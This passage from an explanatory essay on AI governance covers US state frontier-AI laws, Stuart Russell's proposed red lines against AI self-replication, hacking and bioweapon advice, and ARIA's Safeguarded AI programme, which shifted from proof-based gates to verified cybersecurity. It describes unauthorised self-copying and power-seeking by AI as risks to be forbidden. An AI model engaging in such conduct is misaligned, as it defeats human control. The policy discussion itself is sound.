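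Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as similar enough to form a national standard in practice. At the federal level, the White House accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will choose auditors before they know what the auditors have to check.

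### Russell's red lines

Stuart Russell would put a heavier burden on developers than any of these laws does. In "Make AI safe or make safe AI?", reprinted with a critic's comments in the blog post *Red lines* (2025), he argues that "safety" and "harm" are too vague to regulate. He wants governments to list specific, obviously unacceptable behaviours instead, and developers to have to show that their systems won't engage in them. China Daily (2025) quotes three of his examples: copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computer systems, and advising terrorists on biological weapons.

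This avoids much of the difficulty of defining harm to tenants or to a city, because people only have to describe a few things that the AI system must not do, rather than everything that could go wrong in the world.

Versions of the proposal differ in how strong the evidence must be. In *Red lines*, Russell wants developers to have high confidence, supported by formal arguments. Russell and Bengio also signed a joint statement, available in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*, that would require developers to demonstrate compliance to regulators both while training the most advanced models and before deploying them. If a system crossed a red line anyway, its operators would have to shut down every copy immediately.

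In the talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, Russell says that if engineers properly build AI systems to be safe by construction, they won't have to test them at all. He also wants the field to become more like aviation and nuclear power. Those industries are a poor model for doing without tests, since even DO-333, aviation's supplement on formal methods, still requires some tests.

One objection is that red lines are hard to draw. A security company may want an AI system to break into a client's computers with the client's permission, and an administrator may ask an agent to make a backup copy of itself. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* accepts that there will be a grey area, and suggests defining what is clearly allowed and what is clearly forbidden, then studying cases to narrow the grey area. But it also suggests defining power-seeking as an action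 that substantially increases an AI system's ability to achieve goals in future. That definition could forbid an agent from installing faster software or earning a large fee. Copying is easier to define because it involves identifiable events, such as a file leaving a computer.

Whether a system crosses a line can also depend on people and facts outside it. Whether an answer about growing bacteria helps a terrorist depends on who reads it and what they already know. A regulator could ban the answer for everyone, but then medical students couldn't get it either.

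The most practical objection is that developers of today's language models couldn't comply. *AI governance through global red lines* concedes that they "probably" cannot prove their systems will stay within the lines, because nobody understands the models' internal workings well enough. It adds that a successful analysis would probably show that the models cross the lines, since they learn by imitating people. A low failure rate in tests isn't enough either, because attackers search for the failures.

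Supporters reply that the required level of safety should depend on how much protection people need, not on what developers can achieve, and that developers who can't meet it should redesign their systems. This is reasonable if the alternative is a serious risk of extinction. But the requirement would take every current chatbot off the market, even for safe and valuable uses, and a country that imposed it alone would still face systems built elsewhere. Supporters therefore want an international agreement. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent people called on governments to reach one by the end of 2026. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a later meeting at which 76 experts from 16 countries were still working on which risks should count as unacceptable.

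### How ARIA's programme changed course

In 2024, ARIA, the British funding agency, set out to show through its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme that a gate for advanced AI could work in practice. Under Dalrymple's 2024 thesis, the programme's founding document, AI would be used to build world models, search for proofs and train controllers that are easy to verify. One sample specification requires the chance of harm, relative to doing nothing, to stay below one in 10,000. The programme would demonstrate the system in at least one real setting, such as balancing a power grid or planning clinical trials.

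Its larger aim was political, and Dalrymple hoped to create a worldwide scientific consensus that people could become safe from rogue AI within 15 years while using the most advanced AI only behind such gates. In the meantime, the gated systems would have to produce more than 5% of the economic value of unrestricted AI. Under certain assumptions, agreeing to wait would then be a Nash equilibrium, meaning that nobody would gain by changing course alone. If the wait were much longer or the interim benefits much smaller, a country might do better by breaking the agreement.

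The programme had reserved £18 million for a non-profit organisation to develop the necessary machine learning, but cancelled the award in November 2025, shortly before applications closed. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Many of the abilities the money was meant to develop would therefore soon arrive anyway, and the programme would more likely than not have rejected every applicant. It redirected the £18 million to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs.

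Ammann's programme then dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems such as power grids. It explains on its website that AI progress had falsified the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. The programme had planned to show that people could get the benefits of advanced AI through a gate at much less risk than through an ordinary chatbot. The change matters for any proof requirement, because a gate doesn't protect anyone from a person who can run a similar model without one.

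Nora Ammann took over from Dalrymple, who stayed on as an adviser, and her May 2026 thesis replaced the original. She concludes that international agreement on gates is now less likely to come in time, and aims instead to make society more resilient to attacks. The programme starts with cybersecurity, and has since given £22 million to eight projects in that field. Dalrymple's leading candidate for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, which increasingly connect over the internet instead of private wires.

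Ammann's call for proposals argues that software security is well suited to proof because a network attacker can only send bits to code. If engineers specify everything the code may do and prove that it does nothing else, the attacker has no unintended behaviour to exploit. This argument does not cover phishing, wrongly configured systems or tampering by suppliers. The call estimates that attacks relying on none of these cause only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks. Since the specification or the trusted base may still be wrong, an independent team will try to break each system every eight weeks.

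This gives proof a much smaller role than the 2024 plan did. A verified firewall protects its owner whether or not anyone else has one, so it works without a treaty. But it does not stop a developer from taking a dangerous action. The new thesis also raises the problem Dickson saw with the DNA synthesizer, which is that a regulator needs good reason to believe a proof describes the system being offered.

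The programme still hopes to help with models of epidemics, the climate and the economy. Ammann writes that verification of these models may have to aim for consistency instead of correctness. In an epidemic model, for example, a computer could prove that the numbers of healthy, infected and recovered people always add up to the whole population. This would catch some real mistakes, but a standard model would pass the check whether it assumed that each infected person initially infects 1.2 others or 3. It would predict that the disease eventually infects 31% of the population under the first assumption and 94% under the second.
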